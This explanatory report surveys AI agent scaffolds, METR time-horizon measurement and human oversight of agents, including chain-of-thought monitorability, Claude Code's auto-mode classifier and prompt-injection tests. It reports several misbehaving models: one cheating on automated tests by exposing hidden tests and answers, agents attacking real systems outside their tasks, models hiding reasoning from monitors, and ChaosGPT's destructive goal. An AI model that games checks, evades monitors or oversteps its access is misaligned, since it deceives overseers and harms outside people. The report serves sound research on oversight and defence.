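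Companies have put much more work into their own coding scaffolds. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked whether that work improved results on its set of long software tasks. METR usually runs models in one of two general scaffolds, a plain ReAct loop or Triframe. Before each action, Triframe runs an adviser, has several copies of the model propose actions, and has others rate them. METR compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. Codex is also a simple loop, but it has a better file editor and longer instructions.

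To measure the uncertainty, METR used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the comparison for each one. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of samples, so the results favored neither scaffold. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5% of samples, which favors Triframe, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

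Agents in the specialised scaffolds sometimes behaved in ways that suited a conversation better than a test. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user to accept. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code recognised that its solution was poor only at the last of its four planned steps, and it submitted the solution anyway. METR suspects that the model was reluctant to reopen items it had already checked off.

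METR also tested whether a larger token budget would help Claude Code. It raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed. However, the comparison covers only two models, and it used the general version of GPT-5 instead of the one OpenAI had trained for Codex, which might have done better.

### Where the scaffold makes a large difference

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records agents' accuracy and cost. The data covers 18 models on benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The leaderboard typically runs a model both in a general scaffold, where the model acts by writing Python, and in one made for the benchmark.

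In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold let agents reach the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The researchers estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold each year, so this saving was equivalent to roughly two years of progress. Most specialised scaffolds also improved accuracy, but some did so by using many more tokens.

The effect of changing scaffolds also depended on the model. On a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that had the model debug its own code made every model more accurate and cost less to run. But on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research questions, changing scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. METR's preliminary results hinted at the same pattern, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Models may therefore rank differently in different scaffolds.

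Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether the model or the scaffold explained more of the differences in scores. The benchmark and the cost of a run together explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold to the calculation improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

This doesn't mean that scaffolds have driven most of the progress since 2022. The share of variation that each factor explains depends on which models and scaffolds are in the data. All 18 models were among the leading ones of their time, so they differed less than models ranging from GPT-3 to today's would. Most of the scaffolds also appeared on only one benchmark, so their effects are hard to separate from the benchmark's. The researchers note that their data can't show how much scaffolds have improved over time, and that the specialised ones may be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to work well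 elsewhere.

The two sets of results are compatible. METR compared capable general scaffolds, gave the agents large budgets and measured only what they could finish. The leaderboard comparison includes cost and often sets a scaffold made for one kind of task against a general one. A developer who pays by the token has good reason to care about the scaffold, even if a simple loop can eventually solve the same problems.

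Scaffolds may also have mattered more for older models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that LATS, the tree-search method from that year, improved performance about as much as training with ten times the computing power. Tree search adds less once a model has learned in training to recover from failed calls by itself.

Progress in scaffolds and progress in models are also not independent. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the scaffold to suit the model, while an outside developer can only change the scaffold. Claude models with Claude Code did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that joint development might be the reason, though their data can't confirm it. If so, the score can't be clearly divided between scaffold and model,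 because the model learned to work with that particular scaffold.

### How long a task an agent can finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which METR uses to measure agents' overall ability. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, that an agent completes half the time. In May 2026, METR warned on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer and reported that models' abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

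Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for the horizon before the update, which is eightfold growth per year. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time since GPT-2 at 196 days, which is less than fourfold growth per year.

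To measure the horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of the successful attempts. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in a simple form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β were 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 3 hours, and one third of the time on tasks of 24 hours.

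The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and the agent usually works several times faster than they do. An agent's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from even. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on an earlier set of tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who already knew the software might finish much sooner.

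The exact length of the time horizons in hours is less certain than their growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis handled human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

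Equal growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete may not mean equal progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive, but not the growth beyond half an hour.

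### What the horizon leaves open

Better scaffolds are unlikely to be the main cause of the rising trend in time horizons, because METR was still using a ReAct loop in June 2026 and had found no clear advantage in the specialised scaffolds it tested. Scaffolds could in principle contribute, since a time horizon depends on both the model and the scaffold, and METR chooses a scaffold to suit each new model after trying the model on a small set of tasks.

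Even if better models account for most of the improvement, the measure can't show what made them better. A newer model may have had more general training, more reinforcement learning or more training in tool use, and it may also use more tokens per task. To separate these causes, researchers would need versions of the same model that differ in only one of them.

Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, since a program can check the answers. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Training on checkable rewards would produce this pattern. However, an agent can also test its own code while it works, which it can't do for a research idea, so the agent's loop probably contributes to the difference.

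Models can cheat on tasks that are checked automatically. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model submitted code that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. Reinforcement learning could encourage cheating, because a model gets the same reward however it passes an automatic check. But METR believes that the scaffold's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so the behaviour may not come from the model alone.

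## How far can a person oversee an agent built this way?

The early designs gave people several ways to control an agent. ReAct let users read and edit the agent's thoughts, and Auto-GPT let them approve or refuse each command. ReAct also gave its agents no tools that could do harm. Written thoughts still reveal a lot, but newer models can do more without writing their thoughts down. Approval protects users less than it seems, because people approve almost everything. Limits on tools are the most dependable control because they work regardless of what the model is thinking, but they also restrict what the agent can do.

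### Editing a thought

Yao and colleagues claimed that ReAct's trajectories are easier to interpret than those of an agent without thoughts. A reader can tell which facts came from an observation and which the model supplied from its training, and can see the model's stated reasons for its actions. If the agent goes wrong, a person can correct it by rewriting a thought.

The ReAct paper demonstrated this in ALFWorld, the simulated household. The agent failed one task because its 17th step, a thought, contained a made-up statement. In a second version of the run, a person deleted it and let the agent continue. At step 23, the person added hints to another thought, and the agent completed the task.

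The edits worked because every later action depends on the transcript, including the agent's thoughts. The person edited only two thoughts instead of typing tens of actions. An acting-only agent is harder to correct, because replacing one bad action adds no reasoning to the transcript that would change the next action.

This is a single example, and Yao and colleagues left a systematic study for later. It shows that a thought can influence an agent's actions, but not that the thoughts mention everything that influences those actions. In the WebShop run described earlier, the model wrote that a pack of six was a good option and then chose the pack of sixteen, so anyone relying on the thought would have expected a different purchase.

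Many users can no longer read the full thoughts, let alone edit them. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues companies' tools for overseeing models, OpenAI gave developers only summaries of its models' reasoning as of May. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out of their replies by default. Even a good summary can omit details that would have worried a reader.

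### How much the written reasoning reveals

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) covers monitoring of actions, outputs and other evidence, as well as written reasoning. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so developers commonly have another model read it and flag anything suspicious.

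*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) recommended investing in monitoring models' reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warned that this approach might be fragile. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning when asked to. This was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't use it to mislead a monitor.

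Later results were less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two abilities that could make monitoring harder. A model that can solve problems without writing any reasoning would leave a monitor with less to read, and a model that can control what its reasoning contains could make the text misleading.

The researchers found that models could do more without written reasoning if their base model was better at predicting text. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. In March, the company had found that this control fell as models received more training after the base stage, so the effect may depend on the kind of training. The researchers call both abilities imperfect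 proxies for how well a model can be monitored, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

This creates an awkward trade-off, because developers train base models to predict text well. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

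AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

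According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

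These tests measure what models can do, not what they usually do. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) of METR looked at recent incidents in which agents pursued goals their supervisors would not have approved of, including hacking other companies. The agents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in the logs, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. Rein still advises developers to treat an agent's transcript as untrusted and to protect the systems that record it. So a suspicious thought is still a useful warning, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

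Developers can also damage this evidence through training. If they penalise suspicious thoughts, a model may learn to write innocent-looking ones without behaving any better. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among several concerns, along with the risk that developers accidentally include the reasoning in the text they grade. Readable reasoning isn't enough by itself. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold, including that the monitor catches the harm.

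### Auto-GPT's approval prompt

Auto-GPT showed the user the proposed command and waited for a response, so oversight didn't depend on the user interpreting its thoughts correctly. According to its README, the user could type `y` to run the command, `n` to exit the program, or some feedback for the model. Typing `y -5` approved the proposed command and the next four, which the model hadn't written yet.

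Continuous mode removed the prompt altogether. The README said this mode was "NOT recommended" and could cause the program to run forever or do things the user wouldn't normally authorise. Users could stop the program by pressing Ctrl+C. AutoGPT's later user guide repeated the warning but also described a setting that limited the number of cycles. Richards, the program's creator, said in remarks quoted by DirectIndustry that human supervision was "still recommended".

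In April 2023, one user turned on Auto-GPT's continuous mode and told the program to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The Decoder reported that the user also gave this agent, named ChaosGPT, the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI".

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* reports that ChaosGPT then searched for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb. It decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers. It also started a GPT-3.5 helper to do more research, but the helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to make the helper ignore its instructions, failed, and went back to searching by itself. At the time of the article, the experiment had produced two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

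ChaosGPT explained its steps, so its user could see its goal, but the user had given it that goal. Approval can protect users from an agent's mistakes, but it can't protect other people from a user with harmful goals. ChaosGPT was harmless mainly because it could do little more than search the web and tweet.

### How often people simply approve

For a long time, Claude Code asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the approval requests turned off.

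A high approval rate isn't necessarily a problem, since most commands are safe, but people need to notice the dangerous ones. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in a test environment, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

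A classifier model that judges whether an action is safe to run blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human approval would have raised the total very little, to 943 (89.6%).

Real users may be more careful than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the test.

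People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably harmless but not what the user wanted. Even so, asking people to approve a whole plan seems a better use of their attention than asking them about every command.

### Letting a classifier decide

In August 2026, Anthropic began making this classifier the default for individual and team subscribers. In this setting, called auto mode, Claude Code handles actions as follows:

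- It immediately runs tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions the user's own rules allow.
- It also edits files inside the project without asking, because the user can review those edits afterwards.
- It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

If the classifier blocks an action, the model receives the refusal as an observation and can look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks the user to take over.

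The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's thoughts. Anthropic removes them so that they can't mislead the classifier, for example by stating that the user has already agreed. ReAct takes the opposite approach, in which a person reads the thoughts. Anthropic considers the two methods complementary. A model that hides its intentions may still attempt an action that the classifier blocks, while a monitor reading the thoughts may catch a harmful plan of innocent-looking actions.

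The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter decides yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Data leaks missed |
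|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a session with 200 harmless actions, the filter alone would wrongly block about 17, while both stages together would block about one. But the second stage only reviews actions the filter has blocked, so it can't catch dangerous actions the filter missed and may release some that it blocked correctly.

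In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some code changes, for instance, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says that auto mode may be worse for people who actually check every action, and it recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

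### Limiting the tools

Yao and colleagues avoided most of these problems by choosing harmless tools. Their agents could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and the purchases in WebShop weren't real. Neither site contained private information. The researchers warned that an agent with wider access to the web or the physical world might look up private information or do damage.

Auto-GPT had riskier commands, including ones that deleted files and ran Python code. According to its user guide, the agent could normally access files only in its own workspace folder, and users could disable individual commands. But a general-purpose command can bypass such restrictions. Unless something else confines the code, a Python program can delete a file even if the user has disabled the delete command. For the same reason, Claude Code's auto mode ignores any user rule that would let all Python programs run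 unchecked.

A sandbox is a more reliable limit because it restricts what any program inside it can reach. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the internet weakens the isolation.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which agents had internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real people and systems outside the task. AISI paused its riskiest tests and, before resuming most of its work, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them.

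### Instructions hidden in observations

Even an agent with a well-meaning user can receive harmful instructions. The scaffold puts the user's request, the model's thoughts and the results of its tools into one context, and all of this text can influence the next action. This is why a person can redirect the agent by editing a thought. It also makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent will read. Training can teach a model to treat tool results only as information, but the basic loop doesn't enforce this.

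A subagent's answer can also be unsafe, because the subagent may have read a hostile page. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks a task when the main agent delegates it and reviews the subagent's actions before the main agent receives the answer.

Auto mode has two defences against prompt injection. One program scans the tool results and adds a warning if they seem to contain instructions for the agent. A classifier then compares the agent's proposed action with what the user asked for. The classifier doesn't receive the tool results, so hostile text in them can't influence it directly.

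Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test these defences with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review, which OpenAI has since updated.

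None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but if they had all been independent, the true success rate could still have been as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. They were repeats of 72 scenarios, and if the repeats added no information, the limit would be about 4%. The attacks were also designed in advance against an older Claude model, while a real attacker could keep adjusting them to the current one. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions. The classifier initially missed 12% of them, and still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it.

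The damage from a successful prompt injection depends on what the agent can do. Someone could have planted instructions in a Wikipedia page for ReAct's agent to read, but the agent's only actions were search, lookup and finish, so the worst likely result was a wrong answer.
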